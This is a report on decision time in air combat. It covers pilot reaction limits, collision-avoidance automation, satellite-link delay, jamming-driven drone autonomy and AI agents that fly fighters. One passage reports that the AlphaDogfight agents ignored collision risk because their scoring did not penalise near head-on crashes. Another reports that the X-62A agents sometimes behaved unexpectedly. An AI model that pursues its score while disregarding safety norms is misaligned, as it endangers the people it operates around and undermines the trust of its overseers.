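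*T = T₀ + a log₂ N*

Here *T* is the average response time and *N* is the number of equally likely alternatives. *T₀* is the time taken by steps that do not depend on *N*, such as sensing the signal and moving the hand, and *a* is the time added each time *N* doubles. With plausible laboratory values of 0.2 seconds for *T₀* and 0.15 seconds for *a*, a response takes 0.35 seconds with two choices, 0.5 with four and 0.65 with eight. Hick's version used *N* + 1, because the person must also judge whether a signal has appeared at all.

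Practice weakens the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. Choice also has little effect on the speed of eye movements, which everyone practises all day. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, having two targets to choose from delayed a glance by only about 0.04 seconds.

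How often and how recently someone has encountered a signal also affects how quickly they respond. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) kept both constant for some signals while changing the total number of alternatives. The delay caused by having more alternatives fell by about two-thirds. A pilot might therefore respond faster to an opponent's common manoeuvre than to an emergency last practised a year ago, even if both require the same movement of the stick.

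### The 12.5-second estimate

Hick's law describes people who already know what each signal means. In the air, a pilot usually has to work that out first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, publishes a breakdown of the time a pilot needs to see and avoid another aircraft. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) gives these figures:

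| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| See an object | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recognise it as an aircraft | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Decide to turn left or right | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Move the controls | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 2.0 | 12.5 |

The FAA took the table from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A99P0168*, on a 1999 collision between two light aircraft over British Columbia. The Canadian investigators had taken it from the US Naval Aviation Safety Center. The table gives one "typical" value for each step, with no range or explanation of how the Navy measured it, so each value needs checking.

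The first tenth of a second applies only if the pilot is already looking in the right direction with focused eyes. The total does not include the one to two seconds that, according to the FAA, it takes to refocus from an instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away. One second for recognition seems reasonable for a small shape against cloud or haze.

A pilot takes five seconds to notice a collision course largely because of geometry. When two aircraft fly straight towards the same point at constant speed, each stays at the same place in the other's windscreen. The pilot sees only a dot that grows very slowly at first, because its apparent size doubles each time the distance halves. A pilot who thought faster would still have to wait for it to grow. A radar that measures the other aircraft's course and speed could remove most of this delay.

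The four seconds for choosing left or right is about ten times as long as Hick's law predicts for two alternatives. In that time the pilot also has to judge where the other aircraft will go, whether its pilot is about to turn and what else is nearby. Four seconds is plausible for those judgements but far too long for a fighter pilot who has already decided how to meet an opponent.

A movement time of 0.4 seconds fits the laboratory results, though the movement may partly overlap with the decision before it. The last two seconds depend on how quickly the aircraft responds, and an agile fighter responds much sooner.

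Allowing 12.5 seconds is reasonable for an unprepared pilot who meets unexpected traffic. The figure is a poor measure of human reaction time, although the 2016 edition of the FAA circular said that "the average person has a reaction time of 12.5 seconds". A fighter pilot who is already watching a known opponent can skip the first three steps. The total is then about 1.4 seconds, made up of half a second to pick a practised response, 0.4 seconds to move the stick and half a second for the aircraft to react.

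The two aircraft that collided over British Columbia met almost head-on. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimates that they had been on a collision course for about ten seconds, which is less than the time required in the table. By the Navy's figures, neither aircraft would have begun to turn in time even if both pilots had seen each other at the start of those ten seconds. Neither pilot saw the other in time, and all four people on the two aircraft died.

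The investigators cite research that a pilot is eight times more likely to spot another aircraft after an alert. An alert can also come long before the pilot sees the other aircraft. According to the FAA, US accident investigators concluded that a traffic alert system would have given 30 to 39 seconds' warning of a 2019 collision near Ketchikan, Alaska. That is more than twice the 12.5 seconds, without anyone having to react faster.

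### What surprise, fatigue and stress add

Drivers who expect to brake usually do so in about 0.7 seconds, but they need about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly enters their path. The foot movement is the same in both cases, so the delay caused by surprise comes before the foot moves.

Surprise can delay a complex judgement much longer. After US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, investigators had pilots fly the same situation in a simulator. Some who turned back at once reached a runway. In one attempt, the pilot failed to reach a runway after waiting 35 seconds to turn back, a delay meant to reflect the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened and choose a response.

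Fatigue makes response times less reliable. A tired person may respond to most signals almost as fast as usual but occasionally take several times as long, or miss one entirely. An average doesn't show these lapses, though a single one can be fatal in a five-second encounter. Stress may speed up a simple response but narrow the pilot's attention, so that they overlook a second threat. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes two dangerous forms of overload in a fighter cockpit: task saturation, in which the pilot has more to do than they can handle, and target fixation, in which the pilot watches the target and neglects the flying.

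### Five seconds, fifty seconds and half an hour

The time available for a decision in air combat varies much more than the time a person needs to make one. The distances and speeds in the three situations below are examples, and the times exclude any radio link delay.

| Situation | Time available | Steering | Tactics | Authorising an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jets 3 km apart, closing at 600 m/s | 5 s | Possible for an alert pilot | Only a rehearsed choice | Only if the target is already identified |
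| A missile 60 km away, closing at 1,200 m/s | 50 s | Possible, but hard to time at the end | Possible with early warning | Possible for one or two return shots |
| A planned strike on a bridge 500 km away, at 250 m/s | 33 min | Possible, though software can do it | Possible | Possible, with time for a second opinion |

In the first case, the jets fly towards each other, each at 300 metres per second. An unprepared pilot who needed 12.5 seconds to start turning would have to see the opponent at least 7.5 kilometres away to do so before the jets passed each other. At that distance, a 10-metre wingspan looks about a seventh as wide as the full moon.

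A pilot who is ready after 1.4 seconds has 3.6 seconds left to manoeuvre. A 9 g turn that reaches full strength one second before the jets pass moves the aircraft about 44 metres sideways, which should be enough to avoid a collision. The pilot can also choose between climbing and turning towards the opponent if both moves are well practised, but has no time to devise a new plan.

Approving a shot might take a second or two if the pilot already knows that the other aircraft is hostile. Five seconds is not enough time to identify an unknown aircraft, consult a commander and then approve an attack. A person can still order the unmanned aircraft in advance not to fire at anything unidentified, but may then lose the chance to shoot.

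The jets' closing speed sets this limit, so a stronger airframe would not change it. Harder turns matter after the jets pass, because an opponent who turns back sooner leaves less time for each new tactical choice. This effect lasts only until the opponent's aircraft slows down.

A missile launched from 60 kilometres leaves much more time. Suppose it flies at a constant 900 metres per second towards a jet approaching at 300. If the jet keeps coming, the missile reaches it after 50 seconds and 45 kilometres of flight. If the pilot instead turns away at 6 g immediately, the turn takes about 16 seconds and the missile has to fly about 83 kilometres to catch up. If the pilot spends 12.5 seconds deciding before making the same turn, the missile still has to fly about 72 kilometres. Real missiles slow down once their motors burn out, so the missile might fall short in either case.

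This assumes that the pilot learns of the launch when it happens. If the first warning comes when the missile switches on its own radar 15 kilometres away, the pilot has only 12.5 seconds. A last hard turn works only if it is timed correctly, which is difficult when the missile closes 1.2 kilometres every second. Software may time that turn better than a person. But a person can often decide earlier whether to retreat, continue the mission or protect another aircraft.

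Fifty seconds can also be enough to authorise return fire. If checking a target and approving the attack takes 20 seconds, one person can approve two attacks in turn before the missile arrives, but a third approval would come too late. An attacker can allow for the same delay by starting sooner. If two jets close at 600 metres per second, they get 12 kilometres closer during a 20-second check, so a pilot who wants to fire at 60 kilometres should start the check at 72. A sensor that detects and identifies the opponent from farther away can therefore give people more time to decide.

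In the planned strike, people may have spent hours choosing the bridge before takeoff, and they have another 33 minutes during the flight to review the decision. Software can steer the whole way and still leave that decision to them. However, a bus might drive onto the bridge three seconds before the aircraft releases its weapon. Whoever is watching then has about as little time to decide whether to stop the attack as a pilot has to decide in the close pass.

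### A machine that takes over just before a crash

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over steering when a fighter is about to hit the ground. It is the clearest example currently in use of a machine acting because a person has almost no time left. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses the aircraft's GPS position and a digital map of terrain height to examine the ground around the aircraft and along its projected path. It repeatedly calculates where an immediate recovery would take the aircraft. The Air Force Reserve Command says the system acts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

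Suppose an aircraft is in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, losing about 177 metres of height each second, and needs one second to roll upright and build up the pull. At constant speed, a 5 g recovery then takes about another 450 metres, so the whole manoeuvre uses about 630 metres. Without a safety margin, Auto GCAS has to start the manoeuvre about three and a half seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. A conscious pilot willing to pull 9 g would need only about 410 metres in total and could wait a little over a second longer.

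The designers made the system intervene this late because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose, to attack a target or to hide among hills. In the same dive, a system that acted five seconds earlier would take over at about 1,500 metres and interrupt attacks that the pilot could complete safely. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter force, lists as a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots might switch it off if they had to fight repeated false interventions.

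Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override Auto GCAS, for instance if the terrain map is wrong. This puts the pilot on the loop for steering, with only seconds to step in. An unconscious pilot needs the protection most but cannot override the system. During a training flight described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, an allied pilot passed out in an F-16, and Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it.

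The US Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2013. By May 2020 it had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin figures that Defence Blog reproduced. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later but undated count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the company's Israeli branch credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the highest of the three counts. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, but the laboratory's count is only one pilot and one aircraft lower. Some of the pilots counted as saved might have recovered without help.

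The laboratory and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, both attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. The laboratory also attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them, while Weber gives 26 per cent of aircraft losses, perhaps because he counts other aircraft types too. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes, but confirming that would require a count of the crashes it failed to stop as well as a list of saves.

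In December 2025 a Taiwanese air force F-16V without the system fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet after its pilot lost consciousness in a high-g manoeuvre, NOWnews reports. Another pilot called repeatedly over the radio until the unconscious pilot woke and pulled up. The aircraft lost 14,000 feet (about 4.3 kilometres), so the calls would probably have come too late if the manoeuvre had begun at 12,000 feet.

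In January 2026 another Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea. A former instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS might not have saved it, because the system cannot work without data from the mission computer. The air force has named a computer failure as a possible cause of the crash. It expects to have Auto GCAS fully operational by 2028, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

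Other air arms are adopting Auto GCAS. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will start fitting it to its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners have combined it with a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, a combination that would avoid most of the human delay in the FAA's table.

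Avoiding ground collisions is unusually easy to automate because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, the terrain stays where the map shows it, and an unnecessary recovery usually does little harm. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares Auto GCAS to a project that uses software to evade missiles, and Defense One (2026) reports that such software dodged a simulated missile with no action from the pilot. But an enemy who learned to trigger this evasion with a false signal could make an aircraft abandon its attack without firing a missile at it.

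## Why is it hard to fly a fighter from the ground?

The time limits worked out so far for air combat don't account for the radio link. A pilot on the ground sees every event late, and every command reaches the aircraft late. The pilot may not notice the delay over a short direct link, but it can reach two seconds over a satellite link, and a pilot who tries to fly a fighter normally with that much delay can lose control. Terrain or enemy jamming can also cut the link completely, leaving onboard software to fly the aircraft.

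### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a pilot in Nevada flies an aircraft over the Middle East. A camera in the nose captures a frame, which takes up to a thirtieth of a second at 30 frames a second. A computer on board compresses the video to fit the radio channel and encrypts it. A transmitter sends the signal to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station. The signal may then travel thousands of kilometres by cable before another computer decrypts and decodes it for the pilot's screen. The pilot reacts, and the command is encrypted and travels back by cable and satellite to the flight computer, which moves the control surfaces.

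Better electronics can shorten most of these steps but not the distance to the satellite. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where it circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. A signal has to travel that distance twice, once up and once down, at the speed of light:

*one way: 71,572 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 0.24 s*

*round trip: 2 × 0.24 s ≈ 0.48 s*

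This is the minimum, for an aircraft and a ground station directly below the satellite. Near the edge of the satellite's coverage, the round trip takes about 0.56 seconds.

Real links are slower. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the delay at 0.25 to 1 second each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the round trip. SatNews (2009) gave 2 seconds for US Air Force drones under satellite control. If that figure covers the round trip, the signal's travel time to and from the satellite accounts for only about a quarter of it. Thurling (2000), in *Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation*, mentions a delay of several hundred milliseconds for the Predator. Even without a satellite, the small NASA drone that Thurling tested within sight of its ground station had a delay of 0.18 seconds.

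Satellites in low orbits remove most of the distance. At a height of 550 kilometres, the trip up and down takes about 0.004 seconds. A signal between continents still takes about 0.04 seconds to travel 12,000 kilometres. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has flown one using such a link and says it significantly reduced the delay in early tests.

### Why late corrections make things worse

Suppose an aircraft's wings are tilted 10 degrees away from where the pilot wants them. The pilot corrects in proportion to the error, rolling quickly at first and more slowly as the error shrinks. If the pilot starts with a roll of 31 degrees per second and the total delay is 0.25 seconds, the aircraft has rolled about 8 degrees when the pilot sees it begin to move, and the pilot can still ease off in time. With a total delay of 1.75 seconds, it has rolled about 54 degrees by then, overshooting by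 about 44 degrees. The next corrections arrive just as late, so each swing is larger than the one before, which pilots call a pilot-induced oscillation.

Engineers calculate the limit by treating the corrections as a wave with a frequency of *ω* radians per second. A delay of *τ* seconds shifts the wave by a phase lag:

*phase lag = ω × τ*

The simplest model of an aircraft assumes that the stick sets the rate of roll, and the angle builds up from that rate. The angle then already lags 90 degrees, a quarter of a cycle, behind the stick. If the total lag reaches 180 degrees, a correction that should have reduced the error adds to it. Designers commonly keep a margin of 45 degrees below that point, which leaves 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, for the delay. The fastest corrections a pilot can make with that margin therefore have a frequency of:

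*ω = 0.785 / τ*

The total delay includes the pilot's own, for which 0.25 seconds is a reasonable value.

| Situation | Total delay | Fastest corrections | Roll rate for a 10° error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | 0.25 s | 3.1 rad/s | 31° per second |
| Shortest geostationary link | 0.73 s | 1.1 rad/s | 11° per second |
| Link with a 1.5 s round trip | 1.75 s | 0.45 rad/s | 4.5° per second |

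With the slowest of these links, a pilot has to correct errors at a seventh of the normal speed. That is far too slow to follow a fighter that can reverse direction in nine seconds or break off the turn halfway, though it may be enough to keep a surveillance drone circling over a town. The pilot can also prevent the oscillation by making one movement and waiting for the result before making the next, but this takes even longer.

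A delay in either the picture or the controls makes an aircraft harder to fly. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) cites helicopter experiments in which pilots flew worse with either kind of delay.

### How much delay a pilot can tolerate

Pilots of crewed aircraft met the same problem when designers put computers between the stick and the control surfaces. Smith and Sarrafian (1986), in *Effect of Time Delay on Flying Qualities*, report that the F-18, the Tornado and the Space Shuttle all had trouble with delay during development. The US military then set limits on how long an aircraft may take to begin responding to the stick:

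- **Level 1**, where the aircraft flies well enough for its mission: 0.10 seconds.
- **Level 2**, where the pilot has to work harder or performs worse: 0.20 seconds.
- **Level 3**, where the pilot can still control the aircraft safely but with excessive effort or poor results: 0.25 seconds.

A remote pilot sees the aircraft respond only after the command has reached it and a signal has come back. Over a geostationary satellite, the shortest possible delay for this round trip is nearly twice the Level 3 limit.

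Smith and Sarrafian thought these limits incomplete, because the effect of a delay depends on where it arises. The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, had a Level 3 delay under these limits but flew at about Level 1 or 2. Almost half of its delay came from the springs and dampers of the stick, which the pilot could feel moving. In a follow-up experiment, one pilot flew 17 approaches in a Learjet that could imitate other aircraft. When the total delay was 0.27 seconds, the pilot rated the aircraft 4 if the stick caused much of the delay, but 7 if most of it came after the stick, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A satellite link adds all of its delay after the stick.

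The effect of delay also depends on the task. In research flights with an F-8 fighter, delay worsened pilots' ratings of the aircraft's handling much more when they had to correct a sideways offset and touch down in a marked zone than when they flew a relaxed, straight approach. Landing is therefore among the worst tasks to fly over a satellite link.

The US Air Force long avoided the problem by using two crews for each flight. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* describes the arrangement for Predators and Reapers based in Djibouti. A local crew handles takeoff by direct radio link. The link has a range of about 170 miles (270 kilometres), a distance a signal crosses in less than a thousandth of a second. A crew in the United States then takes over by satellite and hands the aircraft back before landing. When Thurling wrote in 2000, nobody had tried to land a Predator by satellite.

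Automatic landing has since made the local crew less necessary. AIN's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery* (2018) reports that a crew about 300 miles away used only a satellite link to taxi an MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, and start six automatic take-offs and landings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, Reaper crews now train to do the same, and the Air Force still requires a human crew for safety. The crew can safely start a landing a second late because the autopilot makes the urgent corrections.

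A computer can also help a person who keeps flying by hand. Thurling gave six research pilots a display that showed where the drone's nose would point once their latest commands had taken effect. With it, they could tolerate twice as much delay, though they did not follow the commanded pitch any more accurately. Gusts made its predictions less accurate because the computer worked from the pilot's commands and a model of the aircraft. In a dogfight, the opponent's next turn would be at least as hard to predict as a gust.

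Thurling's team also found that pilots often flew badly with a short delay if they had just adapted to a long one. If the delay on a link keeps changing, the aircraft might therefore be harder to fly than the average delay suggests.

### Dogfights with a delay

Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, tested how much a delay hurts a pilot's performance in a close fight. He had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 dogfights in a virtual-reality simulator against a software-controlled opponent. Each pilot flew with round-trip delays of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 seconds. At each delay, they flew once from a fast head-on start and once from a slow side-by-side start. Thirtyacre scored the pilot's position near the end of each fight on a scale from 1 (directly behind the opponent and pointing at it) to −1 (directly in front of it).

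A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score was 0.41 lower in the fast fights and 0.47 lower in the slow ones. Pilots rolled too far or not far enough, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also had trouble controlling their speed. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, they often hit the ground.

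Delay had less effect in the fast fights. With delays of up to 0.5 seconds, about the minimum for a geostationary satellite link, the average score fell, but not significantly. Thirtyacre's explanation is that a pilot in a fast fight can hold one long turn and adjust only how hard the aircraft pulls, whereas in a slow fight the direction of the turn keeps changing.

Even with a delay of 1.25 seconds, the pilots on average kept an advantage over their opponent, but Thirtyacre had given them a better aircraft. It pulled as much as 11 g, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g. An aircraft with no pilot on board can pull more g, and this can make up for part of the delay in controlling it from the ground. Between equal aircraft, Thirtyacre expects a delay of 1.25 seconds to turn an even fight into a probable defeat.

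The simulation left out weapons and sensors, and the participants normally flew from the cockpit. One participant averaged 0.67 at the longest delay, so practice and technique might recover some of the loss. The ground pilots of the Firebee and HiMAT used direct radio links, so they avoided most of this delay.

Delay affects decisions about tactics and attacks much less. If there are 50 seconds to respond to a missile, a two-second delay takes up 4 per cent of that time. An operator who needs 20 seconds to check a target and approve a shot would need 22. A remote pilot may therefore react too late to fly the aircraft in a dogfight but still have time to decide whom it may shoot at.

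### When the link fails

The operator cannot fly the aircraft without a working link. A jammer drowns out the link's signals by transmitting on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal reaches it 100 times more strongly. A hill or building can also block the operator's signal as the drone descends towards a target.

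In the war in Ukraine, losing the radio link is a daily problem for operators of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a person steers using video from a nose camera. Most of these drones destroy themselves on impact, so they are not unmanned combat aircraft in the sense used here, but they depend on a radio link in the same way. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian companies responded. The operator flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen, decides to attack it and locks on. Software on board then follows the target in the camera picture and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link fails.

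The technology is fairly modest. The Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking that ordinary digital cameras have had for years. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers describe their Tyuvik drone similarly, saying that an operator chooses the target and the drone then completes the attack.

Bondar reports, based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, that last-stretch guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, for a module costing about $70 from the company The Fourth Law. That figure is based on preliminary data from one brigade.

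Neither source describes a controlled comparison, in which similar operators attack similar targets under similar jamming with and without the software. The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot's hit rate without the software. CSIS sums up the improvement as three to four times more hits, but a rise from 10 to 80 per cent would be eightfold. Front-line operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots typically hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software, so even an 80 per cent rate would multiply their hits by only 1.6 to 2.7.

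In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### Jamming or human slowness?

It is unclear how much of the rise in hit rates came from resisting jamming, because the software also reacts faster than a person and helps unskilled operators, who can learn to use it in a day or less. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds on some FPV links, and a vehicle driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 metres in two seconds. CSIS concludes that such a delay alone may make the software necessary against a fast vehicle. By the phase-lag calculation, an operator could barely fly a small drone by hand with that much delay, so delays this long are probably unusual.

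Long-range drones divide the work the other way round. CSIS describes the Lyutyi, which Ukraine has used against Russian oil refineries. Such drones use software to navigate through the belt of jamming along the border, about 60 kilometres wide, but an operator mostly steers the Lyutyi by hand on its final approach. In both kinds of drone, software does the flying where jamming is likely to be worst. If slow human reactions were the main reason for automation, the final approach should be the first part to automate.

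Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, so a jammer cannot interrupt them and the operator can steer until impact. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press, expects these drones to become more common. His unit tried AI targeting and found it "raw" and poor at following moving vehicles. The cable also removes nearly all of the link's delay, but it does not make the operator react any faster. If pilots like Bohdan prefer the cable to the software, their own reaction time is probably not their main problem.

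UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 Ukrainian news report, names jamming as one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems and also mentions that operators cannot respond within fractions of a second. In Ukraine, jamming has probably been a bigger reason than slow human reactions for moving control on board. For a remotely piloted fighter in a close dogfight, delay would be reason enough to do so even without jamming.

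Jamming and distance may also be shifting the choice of target to software. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports analysts' claims about the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that can find and track targets by itself once launched towards a designated area. One analyst says Ukraine can send hundreds of them to areas more than 100 miles (160 kilometres) away. It is unclear whether an operator still approves each target. If no one does, people choose only the area and the kinds of target before launch, and the drone selects the individual vehicle.

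An expert interviewed by UNN expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

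## How well does software fight in the air?

When a radio link is too slow or too easily jammed for a dogfight, onboard software has to fly the aircraft. In 2020, two programs each beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, and software has since flown real fighters against crewed aircraft. In the simulator, the programs had exact data on their opponent, which an enemy would not provide. Flight tests have removed some of the programs' advantages, but none has removed all of them in a real fight.

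### How an agent learns to dogfight

Engineers train such a program, called an agent, mainly by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in a simulator, gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score best. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained an agent for Lockheed Martin to fly a simulated F-16.

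The agent observed its own position, speed, fuel and attitude (which way the aircraft was pointing and banking). It also received the opponent's position, velocity and attitude without measurement error. Fifty times per simulated second, it set the throttle and the controls that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft. These commands went to the F-16's flight control system, as a pilot's stick movements do, so the agent handled steering and tactics while the existing system kept the aircraft stable.

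An untrained agent almost never aims its gun accurately at an opponent, so if points came only from hits, it might never learn. Pope and colleagues also gave points for aiming the nose at the opponent and for getting behind its tail, and took points away for letting the opponent do the same and for flying too low. Because the scoring differed between versions, one learned to get into a safe position behind the opponent, while two others learned to shoot from any direction, including head-on. Ten times a second, a fourth network chose which of the three to use.

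Each of the three versions took up to a month to train, and the network that chose among them took up to a week. The agent trained first against easy scripted opponents, then against harder opponents, including earlier copies of itself.

When the trained agent ran on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about a millionth. Over thousands of commands, these differences added up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers cut the numbers to fewer decimal places so that the agent would behave the same on both processors.

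### Five fights to none

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a test of whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams entered agents, which fought one another in simulated F-16s. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the final, reports that the winning agent, from the contractor Heron Systems, then beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0 on 20 August 2020. Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, also won 5–0, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

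A pilot evenly matched with Heron's agent would lose all five fights only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the rules suited the software. The only weapon was a gun that fired no shells. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it had the opponent within one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet (150 and 910 metres) away. At a distance of *d* feet, the rate was:

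*damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500*

In the simulator, an aircraft only had to point straight at its opponent to score a hit. A real shell takes nearly a second to fly 3,000 feet. In that time a target turning at 9 g moves more than 35 metres off its straight path, so a pilot has to aim well ahead of it.

Fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality, and the outcome might have been different in a setting they knew, according to GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute. But the simulator also spared the pilots the strain of real high-g turns.

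### Why the software won

The agents reacted faster than a person, had exact information, controlled the aircraft precisely and had no fear of collision. A 5–0 score cannot show how much each advantage helped. GTRI says that Heron's agent won by shooting at its opponents head-on, a difficult shot that pilots seldom take. Lockheed Martin's agent also took aggressive head-on shots.

Quick reactions and precise control both matter a great deal in a head-on gun attack. If two jets fly straight at each other with a closing speed of 600 metres per second, they cross the gun's entire range, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in less than 1.3 seconds. If the opponent swerves at the start, a pilot who needs half a second to choose a practised response has less than 0.8 seconds left to aim. A software agent can issue 25 commands in that half-second. It must also keep the nose within one degree of the target,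 which allows an error of 16 metres at the far end of the range and less than 3 metres at the near end.

Exact information helps throughout the fight. A pilot can lose sight of an opponent behind the aircraft or against the sun, and has to judge by eye how fast the opponent is turning. The agents always had the opponent's position and rates of turn. DARPA could have measured the value of quick reactions by delaying an agent's data by half a second, and the value of exact information by adding errors to the data.

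The agents disregarded risk because of how their designers scored them. The two shooting versions of Lockheed Martin's agent lost points for coming under fire and for flying too low, but not for almost hitting an opponent head-on. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the agent that beat the pilot had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

An air force might risk losing a $20 million unmanned jet in a collision because nobody is on board. This advantage has little to do with slow human decisions, since a remote pilot could take the same risk.

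### The X-62A dogfights of 2023

DARPA and the US Air Force next put agents into the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The jet made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that September it fought a crewed F-16 over California. Kohler (2024) says in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an official account, that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles (1,900 kilometres) an hour.

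Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off, but they never had to during the dogfights. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles an hour and still flying straight at each other when they were 2,000 feet apart, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision. An alert pilot needs about 1.4 seconds to begin a turn, so the safety pilots would have had to step in earlier, at the first sign that the agent was breaking the rules of the exercise.

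Under those rules, the agent could no longer ignore risk. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force's test pilot school, as saying that an agent earns trust by achieving its objectives while obeying the norms that human pilots learn. He added that the agents sometimes behaved in ways the testers did not expect. Officials acknowledged gaps between simulation and flight but refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security.

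The engineers could change the software quickly, loading new versions while the jet waited to take off and switching between versions of an agent in the air. Over the 21 flights, they made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

The X-62A's agent still had excellent information about its opponent. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), an Air Force test pilot explains that the opponent sent the agent its own data, so the agent did not have to find it with sensors. That data might be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits per second that software has to interpret.

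In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A while software flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the Air Force was planning more than 1,000 unmanned warplanes, the first to operate by 2028, although the technology was not yet fully developed.

### Beyond visual range in a Gripen E

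*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) reports that dogfights are the most common task for agents that learn air combat, even though most air combat now takes place at longer range. At that range, the critical choices include when to use the radar and when to fire a missile. When a missile takes 50 seconds to arrive, fast reactions matter less, and it matters more to judge correctly what the opponent can see and intends to do.

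The Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's agent, Centaur, for this kind of combat in a Gripen E fighter between 28 May and 3 June 2025. According to Saab, Centaur made three flights, flying the aircraft through complex manoeuvres and signalling to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real aircraft, a Gripen D. The pilot handed steering and tactics to Centaur but kept the decision to fire. Saab did not announce a win-loss record.

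### Twenty-seven intercepts with a real sensor

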